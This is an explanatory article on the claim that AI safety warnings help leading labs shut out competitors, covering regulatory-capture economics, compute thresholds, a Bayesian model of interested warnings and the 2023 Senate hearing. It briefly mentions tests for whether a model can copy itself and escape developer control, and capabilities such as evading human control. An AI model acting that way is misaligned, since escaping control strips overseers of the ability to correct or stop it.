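# The claim that AI risk warnings serve leading AI companies by shutting out their competitors

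## What the accusation says and the terms it uses

Since 2023 the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems have warned that these systems could cause a catastrophe, and several have asked governments to regulate them. Critics say the warnings serve the companies because frightened legislators adopt licensing rules and thresholds that large companies can afford to comply with but smaller competitors cannot. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal paper, describes technology firms that help write the rules for their own industry and thereby "convert public fears into private moats".

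Open-source advocates, who want anyone to be able to obtain and adapt AI models, make the accusation because they expect licensing to leave development to a few major companies. A 2024 essay from Chatham House, a London policy institute, made this argument. Venture investors, who fund young companies, also make the accusation. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* cited Steven Sinofsky, of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, among the critics of President Biden's 2023 order on AI. Some academic researchers put it more cautiously. *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2023) remarked that companies in favour of licensing "may also be the beneficiaries" of it.

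The critics mainly accuse lab executives, such as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. They also accuse independent advocates, meaning people and groups that argue for AI safety rules without being employed or funded by the leading companies. The investor David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, dismisses calls for a slowdown as the work of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", according to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). Critics also blame officials for being too willing to listen, since some of them, according to the Chatham House essay, consult only the AI giants.

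The accusers also have interests. Investors in small AI companies, and companies that give their models away, stand to gain if governments don't require licences. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, question the sincerity of some corporate complaints about regulatory capture for this reason.

### Frontier labs, training compute and open weights

The AI models in dispute consist largely of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a computer adjusts during training until the model predicts text or other data well. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines a frontier AI model as a highly capable foundation model that could have capabilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety. A foundation model learns from broad data, and developers can adapt it to many tasks. The paper's examples of dangerous capabilities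 include enabling a non-expert to make a new biological weapon and evading human control. A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable models, and the usual examples are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

The word "could" in that definition creates a practical difficulty, because many of the precautions that Anderljung and colleagues propose apply before anybody knows what a model can do. Regulators need something to measure in the meantime, and they usually choose training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is counted in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single operation such as an addition or a multiplication. Biden's order used a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second without a pause, would take about 116 days to reach that threshold, which gives some idea of the expense. Rijo (2026) reports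 in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* that a more recent draft bill with links to Anthropic sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of that in Biden's order, and adds a revenue test of $500 million.

A compute threshold exempts every developer below it, which is a problem for the simplest form of the accusation. A two-person start-up does not train models at 10²⁶ FLOP. If a threshold shuts anyone out, it is more likely to be well-funded challengers about to reach the frontier and people who depend on openly released large models. Anderljung and colleagues treat compute only as an initial filter, because better data and algorithms can produce a leading model with less compute.

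An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Meta began releasing its Llama models this way in 2023, with legal limits on reuse. Writers on policy often call such models "open source", although programmers usually reserve that term for software without such restrictions. A company that instead keeps the weights on its own computers and lets customers send requests to the model can refuse a customer, add a safeguard, or withdraw the model. Once other people have copies of the weights, the developer cannot reliably do any of these things. A rule that holds developers responsible for later misuse therefore burdens open release much more, even if its wording treats every company alike. People who fear misuse regard this loss of control as a danger, while the Chatham House essay argues that central control of the technology by a few firms is a greater one.

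### Disclosure, registration, audit and licensing

Proposals for AI regulation use several instruments, which differ considerably in what they require of a new company. A disclosure rule requires a developer to give the public information about its system, such as its training data or performance. Registration requires a developer to give information to the government, and the developer may face a penalty for using an unregistered model. In an audit, an auditor verifies that a system complies with a law or standard, either before or after release. Licensing requires a developer to get government approval before it may train or release a model.

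These definitions of registration and licensing come from *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024), which distinguishes the two by the burden each imposes. Registration resembles a "check-the-box activity" that lets a government keep watch, while a licence usually requires officials to review and deliberate at length. A company can register by filing papers and then carry on, but to get a licence it must pay for tests and wait, and it may be refused. The accusation is therefore strongest against licensing, though Guha and colleagues warn that onerous registration could also concentrate development in large organisations.

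In practice the categories overlap. American law uses the word "registering" for pesticides, but the Environmental Protection Agency weighs costs and benefits before it approves one, so the procedure works as a licence. *What Should Be Done*, a 2026 newsletter essay with a disclaimer that its views are not OpenAI's, makes a similar complaint about an executive order that President Trump signed that year. The order set up a nominally voluntary testing programme for frontier models. According to the essay, the administration then revoked public access to Fable, Anthropic's newest model at the time, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small set of American companies at the government's request.

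Biden's executive order on AI required companies to report on their most powerful models, but not to get permission before building them. Critics nonetheless objected to it as if it required a licence. Platformer summed up their objections with the image of a government that makes everyone who wants a hammer apply for a licence.

### Regulatory capture and its two forms

Regulatory capture occurs when rules or regulators come to serve the regulated industry, or some firms in it, instead of the public. The economist George Stigler gave the classic statement of the idea in 1971, writing that industries usually acquire their own regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for" their benefit. Wei and colleagues use the term only when a policy outcome is against the public interest and industry influence brought it about. Their definition excludes a foolish rule that no company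 wanted and successful lobbying for a rule that benefits the public. They consider some industry involvement desirable because companies know things about AI that officials do not.

Entry-barrier capture works through rules that burden newcomers more than established firms. *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), a column in The Alpena News, gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, the American agency that controlled entry to the airline business. In 40 years, the board never approved a new trunk carrier (an airline for the main long-distance routes).

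In corrosive capture, companies weaken, delay or prevent rules. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) collects studies of both forms of capture, and in it Moss and Carpenter judge that industry pressure to reduce regulation is probably now considerably more common than pressure to expand it. Wei and colleagues point out that most commentators on AI nevertheless use "capture" to mean only the entry-barrier form.

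The distinction matters because the two forms imply opposite behaviour. A lab that wants an entry barrier should welcome strict rules if it can comply with them more easily than its rivals. A lab engaged in corrosive capture should resist strict rules or propose milder ones. A compute threshold can serve either purpose, since a low one brings challengers under the rules and a high one may exempt the lab's own models. An expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed described industry efforts to raise the threshold in the European Union's AI Act.

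### The dispute from 2023 to 2026

The argument began over licensing. By late 2026 it also included a complaint from the other side that a frontier lab was asking for too little regulation.

- 16 May 2023: Altman asks a United States Senate subcommittee for safety standards, independent audits and an agency to license advanced AI.
- July 2023: Anderljung and colleagues, who include employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft as well as outside researchers, publish a paper that lists licensing among its options. On 10 July the programmer Jeremy Howard publishes an essay in defence of open models.
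- 30 October 2023: Biden signs Executive Order 14110, with its reporting duty for the most powerful models. Governments and companies meet that same week at the AI Safety Summit in Bletchley Park, England.
- 20 January 2025: President Trump revokes the order within hours of taking office, as *Three Calls Killed America's Latest AI Safety Order* recounts.
- 4 June 2026: Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports on a bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. A safety group objects that the draft does too little about advanced AI.
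- September 2026: Amodei publishes the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September, and OpenAI calls for international technical standards under American leadership on 21 September, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*.
- 16 October 2026: *Politico* publishes a draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers. Safety advocates criticise it widely.
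- 20 October 2026: Anthropic says that it will revise the draft, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports.

### Four claims inside one accusation

People who say that AI safety is a corporate scheme usually make several claims at once. The motive claim is that labs warn of danger for their own gain. The effect claim is that the rules the labs favour would entrench them. The service claim is that independent advocates help the labs, knowingly or not. The truth claim is that the danger is therefore invented. Each could be true while the next is false.

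The claim about motive covers several accusations. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026), a rebuttal, lists three that critics make: that talk of danger advertises the product's power, that it distracts from present harms, and that it helps bring about regulatory capture. The ABC News report adds another motive, the labs' need for new capital before they list their shares. Most of these gains don't require a law. For example, a company that warns of catastrophe to impress investors benefits from the publicity even if Congress never acts.

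A company that wants a law for its own ends may not get what it hopes for. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the act that had created the new Interstate Commerce Commission. He wrote that the commission's supervision was almost entirely nominal and that it would come to take the railroads' view of things. Scholars have cited the letter ever since as proof of regulatory capture. Carpenter and Moss reply that it proves only what one interested observer predicted. Establishing how the commission actually behaved requires looking at its record. Good motives don't establish a law's effect either. Alexander shows that Amodei was discussing the risk from superintelligence in 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed, which is good evidence of sincerity but not evidence of what a licence would cost a small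 developer.

Even if the effect claim is right and a given rule would protect large firms, it does not follow that the people who campaigned for the rule were working for those firms. Guha and colleagues, for example, cite a median cost of $1.141 billion to bring a new medicine to market in the United States, and treat such costs as a barrier to entry. That barrier is not evidence that people who wanted medicines tested were working for drug companies. In AI, advocates and labs have often wanted different things. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, attacked the company's draft as much weaker than Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act. Three months earlier, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, had faulted four companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, for weakening or dropping promises to pause development,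 according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

The phrase "knowingly or not" makes the claim that warnings serve AI companies harder to refute than it looks. Jacob Coxon, an engineer, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and called for a pause in development. According to ABC News, the companies saw his post as an opportunity to show off their own safety efforts. So Coxon may have helped his former employer while asking for something it did not want. That would be a kind of service, but it would not be evidence of bad faith or affect whether he was right about AI.

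The weakest step is from saying that the warnings benefit the labs to saying that they are false, and many who distrust the labs do not take it. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls President Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed, but also objects to leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Inferring a self-interested motive from a false warning is also a mistake. Guha and colleagues recall the alarm over synthetic biology in 2010, when a company's announcement of a laboratory-made life form led to a congressional hearing and fears of home-made pathogens. The doomsday scenarios did not come about, but even if the alarm was excessive, it does not follow that anyone manufactured it to keep out competitors.

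Since the claims are separate, they need separate evidence:

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Motive: labs warn in order to gain | Internal documents or former employees' testimony that link the warnings to commercial aims | Similar warnings from the same people before they had a commercial stake; support for rules that cost the lab money |
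| Effect: the rules they favour entrench them | Compliance costs that fall hardest on smaller firms; fewer new developers after a rule takes effect | Exemptions that work in practice; continued entry by new developers |
| Service: independent advocates help the labs | Undisclosed funding or employment; advocates' campaigns that bring about the rules the labs wanted | Advocates' opposition to the labs' own bills; demands that the labs resist |
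| Truth: the danger is invented | Tests and experience that show the feared capabilities to be absent or harmless | Tests, incidents and technical research that show dangerous capabilities or a loss of control |

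## Economic theory: how safety rules can protect established firms, and why interested warnings are discounted

Economists once commonly explained regulation as a government's attempt to correct market failures for the public's benefit. Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), instead treated it as something that industries obtain from political parties in exchange for votes and money. Most later accounts of regulatory capture begin with this article, although it never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

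### Why an industry might ask for rules

Stigler argued that a powerful industry would want rules rather than cash because a subsidy attracts newcomers, who then share it. American quotas on imported oil cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices, and he reckoned that $2.5 billion in cash would have pleased the industry just as well. But existing refiners would have had to share the cash with every new refiner. Control over entry keeps the gain among existing firms, so he predicted that every industry with enough political power to use the state would seek such control.

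A licence gives that control most directly, because practising without one is a crime. It can limit the number of firms even if officials still grant some applications. The number of licensed interstate trucking firms in the United States fell from about 21,000 in 1944 to about 16,000 in 1959, even though the freight they carried grew immensely and thousands of applicants sought certificates each year.

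Rules about safety or public property can have the same effect. By the early 1930s every American state limited the size and weight of trucks. Heavy trucks did damage roads, but the railroads also wanted to hold back a new competitor. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railroad station but only 7,000 if it served two or more, and so competed with the trains. The number of stations a truck serves does not affect how much it damages the road. Stigler compared the states and found higher weight limits where farmers owned many trucks, where the railroads' average haul was too long for trucks to compete, and where the roads were better. The last result suggests that concern for the roads also influenced the limits, though Stigler noted that states with more to gain from trucking might simply have built better roads.

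Stigler did not think every industry could get what it wanted. Each firm would prefer the others to pay for the lobbying, and small groups overcome this problem more easily than large ones. ProMarket (2021) traces this part of the argument to the economist Mancur Olson. Consumers are numerous and each loses little, so they seldom organise, but opponents who are few and wealthy can make a favourable law harder to obtain or block it. In Stigler's data, members of licensed occupations worked for businesses less often than members of unlicensed ones. He attributed this to employers' incentive to resist licensing. His evidence was weak, because more than half of his estimates were not statistically significant when he examined occupations one by one.

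Regulation also disadvantages large firms in a way that accounts of capture often omit. Politicians count small firms as constituents, so small firms have more influence over a regulated industry than over an unregulated one. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4% of their daily input and the largest only 3.8%. If a frontier lab invites regulation, Congress might likewise write exemptions and favours for its rivals. The labs are few, which helps them to organise, but venture investors and large business customers are organised too.

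### Campaigners who mean what they say

Stigler said little about people who want a rule because they think it is right. Yandle included them in his account of regulation, *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). He had reviewed proposed regulations as a government economist in the 1970s, expecting to teach officials some economics and to hear companies complain about the cost. But many officials already knew the economics, and some industry representatives feared he would succeed in getting rid of costly rules.

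Yandle explained this by comparing it to laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for the laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because they shut down legal competitors for the day. He thought interested groups did best when they could address a widespread public concern, since a carefully written rule could then limit competition while appearing only to serve the public. Regulators had their own reasons to go along, because a simple rule that applies to everyone is easy to enforce and leaves few decisions to get wrong, even if it costs society more than a flexible one.

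The theory does not require the two groups to work together. The Baptists can be sincere, never meet a bootlegger, and still increase his sales. His profit also has no bearing on whether Sunday drinking does harm. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, and the investor Marc Andreessen have both compared AI safety advocates to the Baptists. The comparison can support the claim that advocates help the labs without knowing it, but not the claim that they are insincere or wrong.

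The comparison also fits AI imperfectly. Sunday closing laws did not bind bootleggers, who were already breaking the law, whereas a frontier lab that calls for licensing would need a licence itself. The lab gains only if weakening its competitors is worth more to it than the cost of complying. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle described his own theory as "perhaps novel but crude", and he gave no measure of when such a rule would benefit a firm that supports it.

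### When a costly rule is worth having

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains how a company can exclude competitors by raising their costs. The usual method, selling below cost, loses money at once in the hope of profits later. Raising competitors' costs can be profitable immediately, even if nobody leaves the market, because firms with higher costs produce less. One of the paper's examples is a mandatory product standard, which may exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

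Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small ones. The small firms take the price as given and produce until an extra unit would cost them more than it earns. The dominant firm supplies the customers who are left. When a rule raises the small firms' costs, they supply less at any given price, and the dominant firm can charge more for the quantity it already sells. Its profit rises if

Δp > ΔAC,

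where Δp is the increase in the price at which it can sell its old output and ΔAC is the increase in its own average cost per unit.

Suppose a safety rule costs a company with 100 million subscribers $10 million a year, or 10 cents per subscriber. The rule costs its smaller competitors a dollar per subscriber, and the market price rises by 60 cents. The large company then gains 50 cents per subscriber, or $50 million. If it had only 10 million subscribers, the rule would cost it a dollar per subscriber, 40 cents more than the price increase, and it would lose $4 million. So a company can have good financial reason to support a rule that raises its own costs, and whether it does can depend on how many subscribers it has.

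How much the price rises depends on how customers respond. If they would buy the same amount at any price, it rises by the full increase in the small firms' marginal cost (the cost of producing one more unit). The dominant firm gains nothing if the slightest increase would drive all customers away. An AI company therefore has less reason to want such a rule if its customers can easily switch to a foreign model or do without one.

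Salop and Scheffman also considered whether such conduct harms society. If costs and prices rise and customers want the product no more than before, total welfare falls. If the change makes the product more attractive, that gain must be weighed against the cost. A safety standard may well make AI models more attractive, since people might trust a tested model more. Their measure of welfare includes only consumers and firms in the market, so it omits the main benefit claimed for AI safety rules, preventing harm to everybody else.

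### What a fixed cost does to small firms

The simplest way for a rule to favour large firms is to cost every firm the same amount. A hypothetical compliance cost of $10 million a year for tests, documents and staff would be 0.02% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in revenue, but 50% for one with $20 million. Hardly any business could pay half its revenue and survive. Because the cost does not depend on how much a firm sells, it raises average cost but not marginal cost, in Salop and Scheffman's terms. Firms that stay in the market therefore have no immediate reason to produce less. The large company benefits because some competitors close and others never start.

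The economist Sam Peltzman pointed out that rules that improve health or safety can still reduce competition, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). His first example was the requirement that companies prove new drugs safe and effective, which large firms can afford more easily than small innovators. His second was the Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010, which aimed to make banks safer and led many smaller banks to leave the business.

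Legislators can remove the direct burden by setting a threshold. If the rule applies only to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, and the $20 million company trains no model that large, its compliance cost falls from 50% of revenue to zero. Two other kinds of burden may remain.

A fixed compliance cost can discourage companies just below the threshold from crossing it. A challenger with $400 million in revenue would have to pay the full $10 million, or 2.5% of its revenue, once it trained a model above the threshold. If it expects the larger model to add less than that to its yearly profit, it will stay below, and the leaders will have one fewer competitor at the frontier. But the challenger would also have to pay for computing. Training with 10²⁶ FLOP requires roughly 10,000 chips running for 116 days, which would cost about $56 million at an assumed price of $2 per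 chip per hour. Compliance would add less than a fifth to that, so the price of computing would keep out more companies than the rule would.

As computing becomes cheaper, compliance adds proportionally more to the cost of training. If the price of computing halved every two years, the same training run would cost about $14 million after four years, and compliance would add more than 70%. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, objects to fixed thresholds partly for this reason. The frontier moves quickly, so a threshold that covers only the leaders today will later cover smaller firms that may be unable to comply. He would rather regulate the companies at the frontier than individual models.

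The other burden falls on companies that build on another developer's open-weight model. Suppose the exempt $20 million company adapts a free model released by a much larger developer. The rule makes that developer responsible for safeguards that users of open weights can remove, so the developer stops releasing weights. If the small company must then pay $2 million a year for access to a hosted model, the rule costs it 10% of its revenue even though it is exempt. It may also have to buy from a competitor, which gives that competitor some control over its costs.

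The size of this second burden depends on what developers do. They might keep releasing models below the threshold. They might also have stopped releasing large ones anyway for commercial reasons, in which case the rule would not be the cause. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) model the relationship between the creators of general-purpose AI and the specialists who adapt it as a strategic game, and compare rules aimed at different parts of the chain. Counting the companies above a threshold would miss such effects. The figures in this example are invented, so they don't show the actual thresholds in bills or what compliance costs.

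### Why AI safety rules may be prone to capture

Metcalf argued in the journal *AI & Society* in 2025 that AI safety regulation is particularly vulnerable to capture. According to the Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, he worries that powerful incumbents will exploit safety rules for economic or political advantage, and that captured rules would cause harms and injustices of their own.

Economic theory gives some reasons to take the claim seriously. Very few companies build frontier models, so they can organise easily, while the harm from a badly designed rule would be spread over millions of users. Officials also depend on the companies for information, and where the danger is a catastrophe that has not happened, they have no accident record to check it against. *Law Proofing the Future* adds that agencies find it slow and legally risky to revise their rules, which matters if a threshold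 that was sensible in one year covers the wrong firms a few years later.

However, a regulator's dependence on industry is weaker evidence of capture than it may seem. Moss and Carpenter's *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* (2014) cites work by the political scientist Nolan McCarty on complex industries. A regulator who honestly pursues the public interest may still make decisions that seem to favour the industry, because only the industry has the necessary information. McCarty argues that such regulation can be better for the public than either banning the activity or leaving it unregulated. Moss and Carpenter also cite earlier research in which large firms gain an advantage from regulation without having captured the regulator.

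### What a claim of capture has to prove

Stigler argued that if a rule benefits a group, the benefit is a guide to the rule's purpose. Carpenter and Moss regard this inference as the central mistake of the literature that followed him. Any regulation moves money from some people to others, so a researcher who looks for winners will always find some. An admiring ProMarket essay on the fiftieth anniversary of Stigler's article also calls it an exaggeration to claim, as he did, that industries generally acquire their regulation.

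Carpenter and Moss ask for three things before anyone asserts capture:

- an account of what the public interest requires, stated clearly enough that others could show it to be wrong;
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- action by the industry, with the intention of producing the shift, that was effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

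Showing that an industry had a motive or benefited does not satisfy the third requirement. Even the Civil Aeronautics Board, which refused new airlines for decades, does not quite meet it. Carpenter and Moss call it probably the closest American case but still find proof of the industry's part in it elusive. The evidence is weaker in other famous cases. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission declined to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting, which suited existing stations, and scholars long treated this as capture. David Moss and Jonathan Decker reexamined the record and found essentially no evidence that broadcasters had exerted improper influence. Listeners and manufacturers had wanted the same decision because it kept costs down and protected the quality of reception.

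In an essay for Econlib, Samuel Crombie and Jack Nicastro argue that OpenAI is attempting regulatory capture. They reason that OpenAI has had shareholders to satisfy since it adopted a capped-profit structure in 2019, that Altman proposed an agency to license large models, and that licences are barriers to entry. These points establish a motive and an action. But the essay assumes that licensing is against the public interest and does not consider whether the tests Altman proposed would prevent any harm. A proposal is also not yet a change in policy. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the essay gives a reason to investigate but does not establish capture.

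Carpenter and Moss concede that requiring proof of intent may miss real cases, since an industry's efforts to sway regulators can be hard to document. They accept this because they think false accusations are now the more common error. *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, a study of rulemaking at the American drug regulator, gives this view some support. It found that interest groups were more inclined to call a rulemaking captured when they did not get their way. The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture* raises a separate problem. There is no accepted measure of how much bias amounts to capture, so it is unclear whether one weakened rule or one missed inspection would count.

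Carpenter and Moss address part of that difficulty by distinguishing strong capture from weak capture. In the simplest version, capture is weak if a regulation's benefit still exceeds its ordinary cost plus the loss that industry influence adds, and strong if the benefit is smaller than that total. Suppose that a testing rule prevents $100 million of harm and costs $40 million to run, and that a lab's lobbying adds a needless requirement that costs the public $30 million. The rule is captured but still provides a net benefit of $30 million, so it would be more sensible to remove the needless requirement than to repeal the rule. The public would be better off with no rule only if the added requirement cost more than $60 million. Opponents of AI licensing who prove some capture would therefore still have to show that it was strong.

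The same three requirements apply to corrosive capture, in which firms weaken or prevent rules. Carpenter and Moss mention federal banking agencies that, in the 1990s and early 2000s, overrode state mortgage laws for the banks they supervised. They also suggest that firms unite more easily behind a demand for fewer rules, which lowers costs for all of them, than behind an entry barrier that helps some and hurts others. If that is right, a broad coalition of AI companies is more likely to lobby for weaker rules than for strict licences.

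In theory, then, AI safety rules could protect the leading labs when the costs burden rivals more, customers will not easily leave, and opponents are too scattered to resist. This does not show that a lab sought a rule for this purpose, or that any law has had this effect. Those claims have to be tested against testimony, bills, lobbying records and what happened to competitors.

### How an interested warning can weaken an independent one

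Most legislators and voters cannot test for themselves whether AI is dangerous, so they have to judge by who is warning them. A warning is informative only to the extent that the speaker would have been less likely to give it if there were no danger. Statisticians measure this with the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the warning if the danger is real divided by its probability if the danger is not. Multiplying the listener's earlier odds that the danger is real by this ratio gives the new odds.

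Suppose a listener initially thinks the danger is 10% likely, which is odds of 1 to 9. An independent expert would warn with probability 0.8 if the danger were real and 0.2 if it were not. The expert's warning therefore multiplies the odds by 4, to 4 to 9, and raises the listener's estimate to 31%. A company that gains from warning would do so with probability 0.9 if the danger were real and 0.7 if it were not. Its warning multiplies the odds by only about 1.29 and raises the estimate from 10% to 12.5%. The company may be entirely sincere, but the listener learns little because the company would probably have warned even if the danger were not real.

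The company's warning need not weaken the expert's. If the listener is sure that the two speak independently, hearing both raises the probability of danger to 36%, slightly more than hearing the expert alone. The expert's warning becomes less persuasive when the listener doubts that independence. If the listener sees a 50% chance that the expert speaks for the company, the chance of a warning is the average of the rates for an independent expert and for the company, which is 0.85 if the danger is real and 0.45 if it is not. The probability of danger is then about 17%.

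| Speaker | Chance of warning if the danger is real | Chance of warning if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Belief after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent expert | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 31% |
| Company that gains by warning | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.29 | 12.5% |
| Expert who may speak for the company, at even odds | 0.85 | 0.45 | 1.89 | 17% |
| Company that loses by warning | 0.4 | 0.05 | 8 | 47% |

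That 17% is below the midpoint between 12.5% and 31% because the warning itself increases the suspicion. People who speak for the company warn more often than independent experts do, so a listener who began at even odds should think, after hearing the warning, that there is a 73% chance this expert speaks for the company. An honest advocate is therefore worse off for speaking up, at least in reputation. Evidence of independence, such as a full account of who pays the advocate, can repair much of the damage. If it reduced the initial suspicion from 50% to 10%, the same warning would bring the listener to 26% instead of 17%.

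However, even a listener who is certain that the expert speaks for the company ends up putting the probability of danger at 12.5%, which is above the starting point. The warnings should lower the listener's initial estimate only if the listener believes that people warn more often when there is no danger than when there is, and a financial interest in warning is no reason to believe that.

A warning that goes against the speaker's interests counts for more, because someone who did not believe it would have less reason to give it. Suppose a company would lose customers or investors by warning, and would warn with probability 0.4 if the danger were real but only 0.05 if it were not. The warning is then 8 times as likely if the danger is real, so a listener who thought the danger had a 10% chance of being real would raise that to 47%. Here the company's interest in staying silent makes its warning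 more persuasive than the independent expert's. The company could still be honestly mistaken, which is one reason it might warn when there is no danger.

The cost has to be a net cost, and Salop and Scheffman's model shows how hard that can be to judge from outside. The company with 100 million subscribers paid $10 million a year to comply with a rule and came out $50 million ahead. Its support for the rule would look like a sacrifice, but a company that saw no danger would have supported it too. A listener would learn more if the company backed a rule that cost it more than it could gain at its competitors' expense, or delayed a profitable AI model while its competitors kept selling theirs.

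## The 2023 Senate hearings and what lab executives asked for

On 16 May 2023 Altman asked Congress for rules that would bind his own company, in testimony to the United States Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. The other two witnesses were Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University who had founded AI companies and was well known for challenging the industry's claims. Hendrix published a rush transcript the same day (*Transcript*, 2023).

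Many of the senators already wanted to regulate AI. Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the hearing, opened by playing a speech written by ChatGPT and read by software that cloned his voice. He and several colleagues said that Congress had acted too late on social media and should not repeat the mistake with AI. Dick Durbin, who chaired the full committee, said he could not recall large companies ever coming before the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them".

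### Altman's three proposals

John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness to name two or three reforms in plain English. Altman, according to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), proposed:

- a new agency that would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away;
- safety standards, including tests for dangerous capabilities that a model would have to pass before release, such as whether it can copy itself and escape from the developer's control;
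- audits by independent experts, from neither the company nor the agency, who would judge whether the model met the standards.

Altman's written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), was milder than his spoken testimony. It suggested "licensing or registration requirements" for models above a capability threshold. Registration would have burdened newcomers less than licensing, but Altman did not mention it when he spoke. In his opening statement, he suggested a combination of licensing and testing requirements.

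The senators encouraged Altman, so he did not have to talk a reluctant committee into licensing. Before Kennedy's question, Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, had compared AI to nuclear power and asked whether AI tools should need a licence, as nuclear plants do. "We've been calling for this," Altman replied. Graham then suggested an agency that could revoke licences, and Altman agreed to that too. Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, later returned to the nuclear comparison. However, Blumenthal thanked Altman and Montgomery for having met senators privately to help guide their work, so the public hearing does not show who first suggested these ideas.

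Mazie Hirono of Hawaii doubted that anyone could design a licensing scheme for such a vast technology. Altman answered that he wanted one for systems approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most of the mental work that people do, and not for what models could do in 2023. His proposal would have placed little burden on OpenAI at first, because it was not aimed at the products OpenAI was then selling.

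Jon Ossoff of Georgia asked what threshold the law should use. Altman said that a compute threshold would be easiest, though it would have to change as algorithms improved. He preferred a threshold based on what a model could do, such as influencing a person's behaviour or beliefs, or helping to create novel biological agents. He was answering off the cuff, and the example about beliefs would have set a very low threshold. Marcus had already told the senators about research in which opinionated language models changed their users' views. A law with Altman's wording might have covered many small developers.

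Altman told Ossoff that a new law should not stop innovation by "smaller companies, open source models, researchers" working at a smaller scale, although some rules might still apply to them. When Welch asked what could go wrong with an agency, Altman said that America might slow down while China or somebody else moved ahead, and that regulators might impose a burden that a company like OpenAI could handle but a smaller one could not. He said the pressure should be on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead.

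These remarks are evidence against the simplest version of the accusation, in which a frontier lab asks for a licence requirement that covers everybody. They do not rebut the more careful version, because a well-funded challenger about to reach the frontier would still have needed a licence, as would anyone who wanted to release the weights of a very capable model. Altman told Cory Booker of New Jersey that only a small number of companies could afford to train the most advanced models, and he saw some benefit in having fewer of them to watch. When Booker pressed him on concentration, he pointed to the many businesses that paid to build products on OpenAI's models. The success of these customers may spread the benefits of AI, but it does not give OpenAI a rival at the frontier.

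### What Montgomery and Marcus said

The three witnesses agreed that Congress should act, but differed on almost everything else that Congress might do.

| Question | Altman | Montgomery | Marcus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new agency? | Yes | Not at first; later said she could imagine the need for one | Yes, at cabinet level, and perhaps an international one too |
| Licences? | Yes, above a threshold of capabilities | Potentially, for some tools | Yes, after developers show that benefits outweigh harms |
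| A pause in development? | Not for a fixed period | Doubted that it was practical | Would rather hold back wide release until developers make a good case for safety |
| More lawsuits? | Favoured clearer consumer protection law | Favoured liability based on reasonable care | Useful, but too slow to rely on |

Montgomery asked for "precision regulation", which meant regulating particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses, and not the technology itself. PBS reported that she and the other two disagreed. Her approach suited IBM, which sold to businesses and did not offer a consumer chatbot, and a licence for the most capable models might likewise have suited OpenAI. This overlap with business interests is weaker evidence of bad faith than it may seem, because even honest executives would probably have disagreed along these lines, since people tend to notice the risks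 and remedies that their own work makes familiar.

Marcus wanted a safety review before wide release like the one for new medicines, an agency able to recall products, and public money for safety research. He was also the witness who used the term "regulatory capture", which he called "the other obvious peril" after Altman had answered Welch's question about the dangers of an agency. He described a government that appears to act while nothing changes, except that the burden keeps out "the little players". This combines corrosive capture with entry-barrier capture, since the rules he feared would be too weak to protect the public and still too expensive for small firms.

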